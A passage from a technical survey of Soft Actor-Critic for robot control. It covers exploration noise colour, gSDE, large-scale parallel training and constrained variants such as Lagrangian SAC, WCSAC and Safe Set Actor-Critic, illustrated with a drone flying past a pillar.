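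If the drone's full speed is 3 m/s and the policy sits at SAC's default entropy target, each velocity command has a standard deviation of about 0.27 m/s. Successive commands typically differ by 0.38 m/s. At 100 commands a second, following them would take an acceleration of 38 m/s², more than nine times the 4 m/s² at which the drone can brake. The rotors constantly speed up and slow down, but the drone hardly goes anywhere because errors to the left and right mostly cancel. After n steps, the typical sideways displacement is 0.27 × 0.01 × √n metres, or 8 cm over a ten-second flight. At ten commands a second, the same noise would move the drone 27 cm in that time. A wheeled robot that draws new wheel speeds at every step has the same problem, because its small turns also cancel.

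If the drone instead keeps each random error for half a second before drawing another, the typical displacement grows to 60 cm. If it keeps one error for the whole flight, the displacement grows to 2.7 m. These figures ignore the policy's corrections, which would steer the drone back towards its route. Each command has the same distribution in all three cases, which differ only in how long each error lasts.

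*Coloured noise* covers the range between these extremes. Its power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, so a larger β means slower variation. White noise has β = 0, *pink* noise β = 1 and *red* noise β = 2. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 100 episodes of 50 steps per colour. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. The jerkiness of the commands fell 19-fold from white to red.

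Correlated noise also makes mistakes last longer. An error of three standard deviations moves the drone 8 mm if it lasts one step, but 40 cm if it lasts half a second, which is more than the 30 cm margin around the pillar. López and Cruz warn that strongly correlated noise can likewise push their arm into the boundaries of its workspace.

### From gSDE to red noise

*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) introduced *generalised state-dependent exploration* (gSDE). Every n steps, gSDE draws a random matrix and multiplies it by the features in the last hidden layer of the policy network to get the perturbation of the mean command. The same state receives the same perturbation until the next draw, so the robot in effect tries out a slightly different controller for a while, instead of one controller with new noise at every step.

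They trained SAC with several kinds of noise on four simulated walking and running robots, with ten runs of a million steps each, and tested the policies with the noise off. The table gives the average return, followed in brackets by a score for how much the commands jumped during training. A score of 0 means a constant command, and 100 means a jump from one limit to the other at every step.

| Noise during training | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
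|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,562 (2.6) | 2,600 (2.0) | 1,661 (1.8) | 2,216 (1.8) |
| Fresh at every step | 2,994 (4.8) | 3,394 (5.1) | 2,434 (3.6) | 2,225 (3.6) |
| gSDE, new draw every 8 steps | 2,850 (4.1) | 3,459 (3.9) | 2,646 (2.4) | 2,341 (2.5) |
| gSDE, new draw every 64 steps | 2,970 (3.5) | 3,160 (3.5) | 2,476 (2.0) | 2,324 (2.3) |
| gSDE, new draw every episode | 2,741 (3.1) | 3,044 (2.6) | 2,503 (1.8) | 2,267 (2.2) |

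With a new draw every eight steps, gSDE roughly matched ordinary SAC on return and cut the jumps by 15% to 33%. The gain was modest in simulation, but it made training possible on a real robot neck moved by four tendons. Raffin and colleagues first trained the neck with SAC's ordinary noise and stopped early because the rapid commands were damaging the tendons. With gSDE, two hours of training on the robot gave a controller with an average error of 2.65 mm and 2.85°, against 1.32 mm and 2.90° for an existing controller built from a model of the neck. They also trained a four-legged robot to walk in about eight hours and a model car to drive round a track in under thirty minutes, both without a simulator.

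*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) compared noise colours across a wide range of simulated tasks and recommended pink noise as the default. It significantly outperformed both white noise and the older correlated noise that many researchers had used. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) found that PPO did best with a colour between white and pink, and that stronger correlation worked better when more copies of the simulation ran in parallel. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) modelled the colour on babies' movements, which grow smoother with age, and concluded that the best colour depends on how much exploration a task needs.

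López and Cruz tested that recommendation on robot manipulation with 6,000 SAC runs: 50 noise strategies on four tasks, with 30 seeds each. No strategy ended with a significantly higher success rate than white noise. Correlated noise sped up learning mainly on the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target. On grasping and placing a block, 15 of the 48 coloured strategies learned significantly more slowly than white noise, possibly because a gripper that stays open or closed for long rarely discovers a grasp. Pink and red noise made the motion clearly smoother, with 53% and 32% of white noise's jerk respectively, so López and Cruz recommend red. Pink may still be better for long tasks, since the episodes they tested lasted only 50 or 100 steps.

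gSDE learned worst of all in these tests. However, López and Cruz drew its random matrix only once per episode, and that setting had lower average returns than a draw every eight steps on all four robots in the 2020 experiments. The comparison shows less about gSDE in general than its last place suggests. Their measurements also come from simulation, and they computed jerk from the commands rather than from the robot's motion.

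Changing the colour of the exploration noise is easy in SAC because the replay buffer accepts data from any source. López and Cruz used coloured noise only to collect experience and kept independent draws in the policy and critic updates. The critic therefore still evaluates a policy with white noise, and neither the training flights nor the final noise-free flights follow that policy. This mismatch could matter because, as *Pink Noise LQR* shows, the colour of the noise changes both the expected cost and the optimal policy even for a linear system with a quadratic cost.

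### What the entropy bonus contributes

The first row of the gSDE table isolates exploration from the other effects of SAC's randomness, because SAC collected that row's data without noise. SAC still kept between 68% and nearly 100% of the return it reached with ordinary noise, because the rewards on these tasks guide the robot at every step. A drone rewarded only for reaching the goal would probably lose far more of its return without noise. In Obstacle2D, where a wall stands between start and goal, noise that lasted long enough got SAC round the wall.

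The entropy bonus also keeps commands away from their limits. The slope of tanh at u is 1 − tanh²(u), which is about 0.01 at u = 3. If a critic error early in training pushes the policy's centre μ out that far, later corrections from the critic reach μ at only 1% of their strength, and the command may stay stuck at the limit. The entropy bonus counteracts this by pulling μ towards zero with a strength of 2α tanh(u), which does not fade near the limit. At u = 3 and a temperature α of 0.2, the pull is 0.4, so the critic's slope has to exceed about 40 per unit of action to hold the command there. At α = 0.01, a slope of 2 is enough, so the protection weakens as automatic tuning lowers the temperature.

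Without the tanh, the entropy bonus has the opposite effect. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin replaced the squashed Gaussian with an ordinary one. The critic then quickly diverged unless it had layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals at a steady scale. Raffin's explanation is that the entropy bonus drove the policy towards very large actions.

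Randomness also smooths the objective, because the policy update averages the critic over sampled actions. A narrow false peak therefore has little influence. With a standard deviation σ of 0.09, a peak 10 units high and 0.02 wide adds at most about 0.9 to the average. The entropy bonus keeps σ from shrinking around such a peak. But a real hazard of the same width and depth also lowers the average by only about 0.9, so training may leave the mean action in the middle of it.

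In Zhang and colleagues' tests, removing the entropy bonus from the critic where it was misleading improved results on the quadrotor and worsened them only slightly on the hopper. FastTD3 drops entropy altogether and explores by adding Gaussian noise of a preset width to a deterministic policy's actions. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, FastSAC did slightly better than FastTD3 on several walking tasks and clearly better on a long dance. The paper hypothesizes that exploring through entropy explains the difference, but its experiments didn't isolate that effect.

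How much randomness to keep depends on the robot. *FlashSAC* varied the target standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.25 on two robot hands and a humanoid, and every setting reached a similar final score. Removing its *noise repetition*, which holds each random draw for a random number of steps, slowed learning and lowered the final scores, so the timing of the noise mattered more than the amount in those experiments. The amount did matter for the 61-joint humanoid in *FastDSAC*, even though its entropy targets of −1 and 0 per joint are both within the range *FlashSAC* tested. On a basketball task, the lower target left some seeds stuck at a return near 300 and averaged about 650, but each target was run with only three seeds.

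### Thousands of simulated robots at once

For a long time, SAC seemed not to work when training on thousands of simulated robots at once, where PPO had become the default. In February 2025, Raffin tried SAC on a four-legged robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's simulator. PPO solved the task within five minutes. SAC with default settings did not improve however long it trained, and the robots made huge random movements.

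The cause was the declared action range, which ran from −100 to 100 for each joint. With the simulator's scaling, this allowed joint targets up to 1,432° from the default position, or about four full turns. PPO was unaffected because it doesn't rescale its actions and its Gaussian starts with a standard deviation of 1, so its actions stayed far from the limits. Even after training, fewer than 0.1% of them fell outside −5 to 5. SAC stretches the output of tanh to fill the declared range, so if its Gaussian starts with the same standard deviation, about 96% of its first actions fall outside −5 to 5.

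Training would not have fixed this easily. SAC's default entropy target allows a window 37 units wide here, while the task uses about 10. When Raffin cut the range to 3% of its original size, gave SAC a network like PPO's and lowered the starting temperature, SAC learned the task. It took 12 minutes, compared with 6 for PPO, and the robot tended to keep one leg in the air.

Raffin then set the range from the actions of a trained PPO policy and tuned SAC's settings for speed. This worked on flat ground for several robots, but SAC failed on an inverted pyramid of steps because its per-timestep noise never produced a successful step to learn from. gSDE solved part of the problem, and *n-step returns*, in which the critic's target adds up several real rewards before relying on an estimate, solved the rest. Around the same time, Shukla's *Speeding Up SAC with Massively Parallel Simulation* showed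 that a fairly standard SAC could match or beat a tuned PPO on training time in four manipulation tasks.

FastSAC made such fixes routine in December 2025. It sets each joint's range from the distance between its default position and its physical limits, so it needs no trained PPO policy. It also caps the policy's σ at 1 and starts the temperature at 0.001. A widely used implementation allows σ up to 7.4, at which a squashed Gaussian centred on zero puts 79% of its commands within 4% of a limit. In 15 minutes on one graphics card, FastSAC trained two humanoid robots to walk on rough terrain while being pushed. PPO struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds.

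FastDSAC, from March 2026, multiplies each joint's noise by a learned weight. The weights must average 1, so more noise in one joint means less in others. During the basketball task, the weight on the left thumb rose to about 8 while those on the legs, torso and throwing arm fell almost to zero. In a Gaussian, a weight of 8 adds log 8, or 2.1, to the entropy, which nearly offsets the loss from cutting another joint's noise to a tenth. Final returns were 1.8 times FastTD3's on basketball and 3.5 times on a balancing task, with about 10% more training time. Part of the gain comes from a second change, a critic that predicts a distribution of returns.

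The thumb can move randomly without harm, which helps the policy meet its entropy target. A drone with three velocity commands has no such spare joint, so it can reduce its noise near a pillar only by being noisier elsewhere in the flight. The basketball policy also shows that a high return doesn't reveal how a policy completes its task. It redirected the ball with its torso instead of its hands because that kept the robot more stable. If the task had forbidden contact with the body, only an explicit penalty or constraint would have ruled that out.

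In *Bridging the Gap* (May 2026), Sabatini, Li and Hutter tested SAC against PPO on seven legged robots, using rewards that other engineers had designed for PPO. They fixed the action ranges, started the noise at a standard deviation of 0.15, used five-step returns, and corrected the handling of time limits. Many set-ups mark a simulated episode that runs out of time in the same way as a fall, so the critic learns that the future there is worth nothing. For the example drone, which earns 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99, that lost future is worth 10, as much as the crash penalty. A critic with this error would treat the end of a normal ten-second flight as a serious accident.

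With these changes, SAC matched PPO's return on the four-legged robots and exceeded it on the humanoids. On the project page, Sabatini and colleagues attribute the earlier gap to "a handful of fixable bugs, not a deep algorithmic mismatch". SAC's results still varied more between seeds than PPO's, and on one humanoid, policies with high reward did not always move naturally.

| Source | Task | SAC variant | PPO |
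|---|---|---|---|
| Raffin, first fixes | four-legged robot, flat ground | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* | two humanoids, rough terrain, pushes | 15 minutes | slower |
| *FlashSAC* | real humanoid, flat ground | about 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| *FlashSAC* | real humanoid, stairs | about 4 hours | nearly 20 hours |
| Sabatini and colleagues | seven robots, rough terrain | slower, at equal or higher return | faster |

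The studies reach different conclusions about speed, and Sabatini and colleagues argue that SAC's disadvantage in training time is structural. They replay each recorded step about eight times on average, compared with about four in FlashSAC and five in their own PPO runs, and their SAC networks are larger than their PPO networks. Rewards may explain some of the difference too. FastSAC's developers trained it on a short list of reward terms they chose, and Raffin suspects that the usual simulator rewards were tuned until PPO behaved well. SAC no longer fails at this scale, but whether it is faster than PPO depends on the implementation and the task.

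### Collisions as training data

All of this work helps SAC explore more of its environment, without accounting for whether the places it explores are dangerous. The entropy bonus rewards varied commands whether or not they are safe, so only the critic can steer the drone away from danger, and it learns to do so from crashes.

López and Cruz follow common practice and begin each run with 1,000 uniformly random actions to fill the replay buffer. For the drone, that is ten seconds of commands between −3 and 3 m/s. If it receives a new random command at every step, it typically drifts 55 cm along each axis. If it holds each command for half a second, it typically drifts 3.9 m, enough to reach a wall in most rooms. Smoother exploration reduces wear on the motors and finds distant goals sooner, but it also makes early collisions more likely unless a safety layer corrects the commands.

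The experimenters protected the real robots with measures outside the policy. Raffin and colleagues clipped the robot neck's tendon forces to between 10 and 40 N. A human safety driver watched the model car and intervened to prevent crashes. Each intervention ended the episode, and the reward included a bonus for every moment without one, so the car learned from its near-accidents.

The studies of noise and of large-scale training measure return, success, smoothness and time, but not collisions, so the number of collisions has to be estimated. If a drone trains for a million steps, its flights average 500 steps, and one in ten ends in a crash, it crashes 200 times. These crashes do no damage in simulation, but they are rare in the training data. A random batch of 256 steps from a full replay buffer contains a crash only about once in 20 updates.

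Parallel simulation shortens the time those records stay in the buffer. With 1,024 copies of the drone, a buffer of a million steps holds fewer than 1,000 steps from each, which is less than one full flight. If one flight in a thousand still ends in a crash, the buffer contains about one crash at any time. *FlashSAC* uses a buffer of ten million steps partly to keep such rare events, and found that a buffer of 50 million slowed learning because recent data was sampled less often. If the critic's estimates near the pillar begin to rise after the crashes have left the buffer, no data will correct them until the drone hits the pillar again.

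## Benchmark experiments: training with a limit on cost

In plain SAC, one critic learns both the crash penalty and the reward for progress, and the designer has to guess the size of the penalty before training. Lagrangian SAC records violations as a separate cost, learns a critic for that cost alone, and adjusts the penalty weight until the average cost meets a set limit. Later methods limit the cost of the worst episodes instead of the average cost, or adjust the penalty differently after a violation. Most of the evidence comes from two related sets of simulated tasks, where a limit usually reduces violations, but the limits tested are loose for a drone flying near a wall.

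### A second critic and a second multiplier

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, write the problem with two constraints:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d and E[ −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H̄ for all t

SAC already has the entropy constraint, with the temperature α as its multiplier. The cost limit d gets a multiplier of its own, λ:

max over π, min over α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0, of

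E[ Σₜ γᵗ r ] + α ( E[ −log π ] − H̄ ) − λ ( E[ Σₜ γᵗ c ] − d )

Minimising over λ enforces the cost limit, just as minimising over α enforces the entropy target. If the policy's cost is below d, the minimum is at λ = 0 and the cost no longer affects training.

To apply this, the algorithm needs to know how much cost each action leads to. A *cost critic* Q_c learns this from the replay buffer, with the target

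y_c = c + γ Q̄_c(s′, a′)

This works like the target for SAC's reward critics, but with a single critic and no entropy term. The policy then minimises SAC's usual loss plus the weighted cost:

J_π = E[ α log π(a|s) − min( Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) ) + λ Q_c(s, a) ]

Suppose the drone can fly straight past the pillar, with a soft Q-value of 6 and an expected cost of 4, or take a detour, with a soft Q-value of 5 and an expected cost of 0.5. Flying straight scores higher until λ reaches about 0.29, after which the detour does.

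The algorithm finds λ by gradient descent on

J(λ) = E[ λ ( d − Q_c(s, a) ) ]

The slope of the loss for λ is the limit minus the predicted cost, so λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The temperature loss has the same form, and its slope is the policy's entropy minus the target entropy. *Research on reinforcement learning-based safe decision-making methodology for multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* applies the same losses to drones. The original version of Lagrangian SAC, which its developers used on a real four-legged robot, limited the cost at each time step instead of over the episode.

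The cost critic estimates a discounted sum of future costs, so the limit must be discounted too. A budget of 25 violating steps, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, has a discounted sum of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. The limit applies to whole episodes from their starting states, but the update for λ averages Q_c over states from the replay buffer. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, justify this for heavy discounting or very long episodes, when any visited state can count as a start, and report that it also works in practice outside those conditions. For a drone, the average could stay under the limit because most of the states are in open air, even when the predicted cost beside the pillar is high.

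The two multipliers can also work against each other, because automatic tuning may raise α when λ increases, as it does when the crash penalty increases. Yang and colleagues recommend a low entropy target for safety-critical tasks, or no target at all.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The critic and the policy take time to adjust to a new λ, and λ keeps changing while they do. Suppose that, with enough training at a fixed λ, the policy would settle at an average cost of 75 − 25λ per episode. For a limit of 25, the right weight is λ = 2. In each round, λ changes by 0.04 times the excess cost, and the policy's average cost then moves halfway to the value at which it would settle under the new λ.

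| Round | λ, ordinary update | Cost | λ, with a proportional term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50 | 4.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 25 | 3.0 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 2.0 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 25 | 2.0 | 24.6 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 28.1 | 2.0 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 28.1 | 2.0 | 24.9 |

With the ordinary update, the cost falls to the limit in round 2, but by then λ has climbed to 3, so the cost keeps falling until it is half the limit. While the cost is low, λ drops below 2, and the cost goes back over the limit in round 7. An engineer who stopped training in round 8 would have a policy that breaks the limit, although nothing had gone wrong with the algorithm. The swings are larger when the policy changes more slowly. If it moved only a quarter of the way in each round, λ would climb to 4.8, and the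 cost would fall to 6 and then rise to 33.

The ordinary λ is a running sum of past violations, known as integral control. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which depends on the current violation, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing. The right-hand columns show the effect of adding only the proportional term, again 0.04 times the excess. In round 1 this term doubles λ. From round 3 the cost is below the limit, so the term is negative and cancels the surplus in the sum. A derivative term would raise λ while the cost was still climbing towards the limit. This example settles unusually neatly because of its constants.

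Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, agree that PID control reduces the oscillation but say such methods are still very sensitive to their settings. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, attribute much of the problem to the cost critic. Early in training, its estimates are poor and λ is small, so the policy keeps choosing actions with high reward and high cost. Old data in the replay buffer makes the estimates worse, and every swing in λ changes the objective the policy is optimizing.

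Their remedy is an *augmented Lagrangian*, which replaces the weight λ on the cost with max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − d)) for a fixed ρ. The weight then rises immediately for any action whose predicted cost Q_c is over the limit d, much as the proportional term raises it for the whole policy. Adding this to SAC did not consistently improve results in their tests. When they also replaced the Gaussian policy with a diffusion model, it met the limit on every task they tried. They conclude that the single-Gaussian policy is part of the problem.

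### The same average, a different tail

A policy that costs 5 in every episode and one that costs nothing in 19 episodes and 100 in the twentieth both average 5, so a limit on average cost allows both or neither. Yang and colleagues (2021) give a smaller example, with two decisions per episode, each offering a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. With a limit of 1.95, a policy that accepts each offer 90% of the time meets the limit with an average cost of 1.8, but exceeds it in the 81% of episodes that cost 2.

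WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) limits the CVaR of the cost, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. For the worst tenth, the steady policy has a CVaR of 5. The erratic policy has a CVaR of 50, because half of the episodes in its worst tenth have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. Only the steady policy meets a limit of 15.

The algorithm needs an estimate of the spread of future costs as well as their mean, so the 2021 version trains a second network for the variance V_c. It treats the costs as normally distributed, which gives a formula for CVaR:

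CVaR = Q_c + k √V_c

The factor k depends only on the chosen fraction. It is 0.20 for the worst nine tenths, 0.80 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst tenth. WCSAC replaces Q_c with this estimate in the losses for the policy and for λ, and is otherwise the same as Lagrangian SAC.

A normal distribution fits rare disasters poorly. The erratic policy's cost has a standard deviation of 21.8, so the formula gives a CVaR of 43 for the worst tenth of episodes, where the true value is 50. For the worst twentieth it gives 50, where the true value is 100. Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this weakness on a toy game whose costs cluster around two separate values. With the normal approximation, the policy stayed within its limit when the limit covered the worst 70% of episodes or more, but became increasingly unsafe for smaller fractions. A version that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution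 met the limit at every fraction, though its returns fell as the fraction shrank.

### Safety Gym and the limit of 25

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei published Safety Gym in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium (2023) is a later version with more tasks. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot moves around a flat map towards a goal or a button, using simulated lidar to measure the distance to nearby objects. The "Point" robot has one motor for turning and one for moving forwards and backwards, and the "Car" is harder to steer. The map contains hazards, circular areas the robot should stay out of, and in some tasks fragile vases or moving obstacles called gremlins. In the "Circle" tasks, the robot earns reward for circling and incurs cost for crossing a boundary. Safety-Gymnasium also includes tasks in which robots run with a speed limit.

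The cost is usually 1 for each step on which the robot breaks a rule, and 0 otherwise. The typical limit is an average of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A robot can therefore spend 2.5% of its time in a hazard, in one long stay or 25 separate visits, and stay within the limit. Entering a hazard does not end the episode or damage the robot.

### SAC beside the constrained versions

Yang and colleagues (2021) included SAC in their comparison with no penalty for hazards, and it took the shortest route to the goal. Their task had one fixed hazard, one fixed goal and a random starting position. They trained each method for three million steps with a cost limit of 15, using three random seeds, and then ran 300 test episodes. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is an on-policy method that tries to stay within the limit in each update.

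| Method | Average return | Average cost | Cost, worst half | Cost, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety term | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| Lagrangian SAC | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, worst 10% | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |
| Random actions | −20.10 | 49.1 | 98.1 | 431.6 |

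Lagrangian SAC met its cost limit and cut the average cost by a third. But its worst tenth of episodes, 30 in all, accounted for 99% of its total cost and had two and a half times the cost of the worst tenth for SAC with no safety term. In those episodes the robot spent an average of 142 steps in a hazard, so it probably got stuck. This is the "rare staller" pattern, in which nearly every flight is clean and a few are terrible, and the limit on the average did not prevent it.

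WCSAC met its limit at all three settings, but only the strictest kept the average of the worst tenth below 15. That setting scored 1.40 less than SAC, which equals seven steps of the task's time penalty of 0.2 per step. The difference is small on a scale where random actions score −20.

The comparison between Lagrangian SAC and the mildest WCSAC is harder to interpret. Lagrangian SAC's limit covers all episodes and WCSAC's covers the worst 90%, so the limits are almost the same, yet WCSAC had less than a third of the cost and twice the return. Something else must explain the gap, perhaps the different critic or luck with seeds. Three seeds are too few to decide, and the table pools them without giving the spread between them. In the paper's training curves for a second task, with randomly placed hazards and goals, SAC again earned more than the constrained methods and broke the limit.

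*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) also reports that methods that limit CVaR, including WCSAC, had fewer violations than methods that limit average cost.

### Safe Langevin SAC on ten tasks

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) reports a broader comparison and introduces a method that changes WCSAC in three ways. The method trains several pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to each update (Langevin dynamics) to keep the critics from settling into the same poor solution. Its cost critic learns quantiles, as in the 2022 version of WCSAC. It updates λ using the CVaR of recent real episodes, because a cost critic that underestimates the danger would otherwise keep λ too low.

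Each method had five training seeds, a cost limit of 25, and 30 noise-free test episodes. The comparison covers only constrained methods, so it does not include SAC without a cost limit. The table gives return, then cost, for the four navigation tasks, and the last row covers all ten tasks.

| Task | Lagrangian SAC | Lagrangian SAC with PID | WCSAC | Safe Langevin SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 15.0 ± 2.7; 20.0 ± 7.9 | 14.9 ± 5.2; 36.4 ± 2.5 | 5.5 ± 2.0; 3.2 ± 1.9 | 11.0 ± 0.7; 16.9 ± 2.5 |
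| CarGoal | 11.9 ± 1.5; 17.3 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 1.0; 21.5 ± 4.5 | 10.3 ± 2.2; 6.8 ± 4.4 | 22.2 ± 4.3; 10.1 ± 2.3 |
| PointCircle | 71.6 ± 5.5; 29.0 ± 1.8 | 62.1 ± 0.5; 12.8 ± 1.9 | 36.4 ± 3.4; 10.7 ± 15.1 | 46.7 ± 3.6; 19.2 ± 20.2 |
| CarCircle | 19.6 ± 10.4; 29.3 ± 11.8 | 28.4 ± 10.8; 11.3 ± 3.3 | 17.0 ± 0.8; 15.8 ± 22.3 | 17.7 ± 0.4; 8.9 ± 12.5 |
| Tasks with average cost under 25 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

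Lagrangian SAC exceeded the cost limit on four of the ten tasks, but by at most five. PID control does not always fix an unstable multiplier. It helped on both Circle tasks but ended well over the limit on PointGoal and on the hopping robot, where its average cost was 48.5.

Safe Langevin SAC was the only one of these methods to meet the limit on every task, and its advantage was clearest on the running robots. On the four-legged ant, it earned a reward of 3,104 at a cost of 3.6, while Lagrangian SAC earned 1,707 at a cost of 13.7. Its results were weaker on the navigation tasks. On PointGoal, it earned 27% less than Lagrangian SAC, and both were under the limit. On PointCircle, a Lagrangian version of TD3 earned 69.6 at a cost of 4.0, a higher reward and a lower cost than Safe Langevin SAC.

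Keswani and colleagues describe the spreads as standard errors across seeds, but some are too large for that. On the swimming robot, Safe Langevin SAC's cost is 2.40 ± 7.00, and five costs that average 2.40 cannot have a standard error above 2.40 unless some are negative. The spreads may instead be over individual test episodes, in which case a cost of 19.2 ± 20.2 on PointCircle means that many episodes went over 25 although the average did not.

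### Barriers and shortened futures

Two other variants of SAC avoid the lag in λ by making the penalty depend directly on the predicted cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, introduced CSAC-LB, whose penalty grows as the predicted cost Q_c approaches the limit d. A standard logarithmic barrier has the form −(1/t) log(d − Q_c), where t sets its sharpness. It rises to infinity at the limit and is undefined beyond it, so it provides no gradient to bring an initially unsafe policy back within the limit. The usual smoothing replaces the curve with a straight line from shortly before the limit onward.

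With t = 1 and a limit of 25, this smoothed version gives cost a weight of 0.05 at a predicted cost of 5, 0.2 at 20, and 1 at 24 and above. The weight does not depend on past violations, so it cannot overshoot as a running sum does. But because the weight never exceeds 1, the policy will keep breaking the limit if doing so gains more than one unit of reward per unit of cost, as it would with a fixed penalty. A larger t raises this maximum and makes the penalty more abrupt.

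CSAC-LB also trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate, just as SAC uses the lower of its two reward estimates, to guard against harmful optimistic errors. The paper reports that CSAC-LB achieved high returns within the cost limits on a range of difficult control tasks and outperformed the methods it was compared with.

AS-SAC, the survival-based variant from Milosevic and colleagues, has no cost budget. Instead, each violation multiplies current and future reward by exp(−κc), where c is the step's cost and κ is a strength the designer sets. At the paper's walking setting of κ = 0.2, one violating step leaves 82% of future reward and 25 leave less than 1%. The entropy bonus shrinks in the same way, because in this model a violation may end the whole decision process. Some rewards in Safety-Gymnasium are negative, so a violation could raise the agent's return by shrinking them.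 Milosevic and colleagues therefore add a fixed positive amount to every reward during training.

The AS-SAC experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. AS-SAC kept its cost well below that of an unconstrained policy and its return competitive, but its results varied more between seeds than those of a second survival-based method in the same paper. On PointGoal, it exceeded the cost limit after one million steps. After three million, its return was 18.1 ± 3.3 at a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4, so its average cost was just under the limit. On CarButton, where a car must reach the right button among moving obstacles, a version with fixed strength either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. The paper notes that difficulty was expected on a benchmark that scores a total budget, since the method does not track how much of the budget remains.

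### When the violation is a crash

If touching the pillar adds 1 to the cost and ends the flight, no policy can have a cost above 1, and a limit of 25 allows a crash on every flight. A drone needs a limit far below 1. Keswani and colleagues came closest to testing such a limit. In a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, they set a limit of 0.1 per episode for collisions and for leaving the road. WCSAC and Safe Langevin SAC did best, with Safe Langevin SAC having the lowest cost, but every method exceeded the limit. They attribute this to the randomness of the traffic. Whatever the cause, meeting a limit of 25 gives little reason to expect that a method will meet a limit of 0.1.

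CVaR adds little when every crash has a cost of 1, because it then depends only on the crash rate. For the worst tenth of flights, a crash probability of 5% gives a CVaR of 0.5, and 2% gives 0.2. A limit on CVaR is therefore just a smaller limit on the average cost. WCSAC helps when some violations are much worse than others, for instance when the drone might either clip the margin around the pillar or hover inside it.

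These results describe policies at the end of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) regard violations as inevitable before a Lagrangian method converges. In the WCSAC experiments, a method that stayed exactly at its cost limit of 15 for all three million training steps would have spent 45,000 of them in the hazard.

The final policy has no per-step guarantee either, because the limit applies only to an average. The algorithm adjusts λ using the cost critic's estimate of the sampled policy's average cost over the states in the buffer. A drone flying in a real room without action noise doesn't sample its actions, incurs actual rather than estimated costs, and encounters different states from those in the buffer.

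### A limit on every step

Ma, Liu and colleagues designed Safe Set Actor-Critic to target the per-step limit directly, in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They first set the limit of several cost-based methods to zero on a Safety Gym task, and none reached zero violations. Their explanation is that a policy that stops making mistakes also stops producing the data that taught the critic where the danger is, so it drifts back into making them.

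They replace the cost with a *safety index* φ, which combines distance and speed. A simple version for the drone is

φ = 0.3 − distance + 0.4 × approach speed

in metres and metres per second. One metre from the wall at 3 m/s, φ is 0.5, although the drone has touched nothing. At half that speed φ is −0.1. The rule is that a positive index must fall by at least a set amount at every step, and a negative one must stay below zero. A second critic learns how much each action changes the index, using ordinary replay data and a discount factor of zero, because only the next step matters. A third network supplies a separate multiplier for each state, so that a safe stretch of open air cannot make up for a violation beside the pillar.

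The drone now gets a signal when it flies too fast at the wall, even if it never hits the wall. Ma and colleagues report zero violations after convergence in all their tests, which covered Safety Gym, simulated driving and a test that ran the policy on a real vehicle's controller. No other SAC variant covered here is claimed to avoid violations entirely.

The claim depends on the index. Ma and colleagues assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that in every state some action satisfies the rule. In the drone's case, braking from speed v at 4 m/s² takes v²/8 metres, and the index reserves 0.4v, which is enough up to 3.2 m/s. A faster drone can have a negative index and still be unable to stop outside the margin, so choosing the 0.4 requires knowing how well the drone brakes. A gust can also cause a violation. The multipliers work only during training. In flight, the drone executes whatever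 command the policy network produces, and no component checks how that command will affect the index.

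## Benchmark experiments: correcting actions before they are executed

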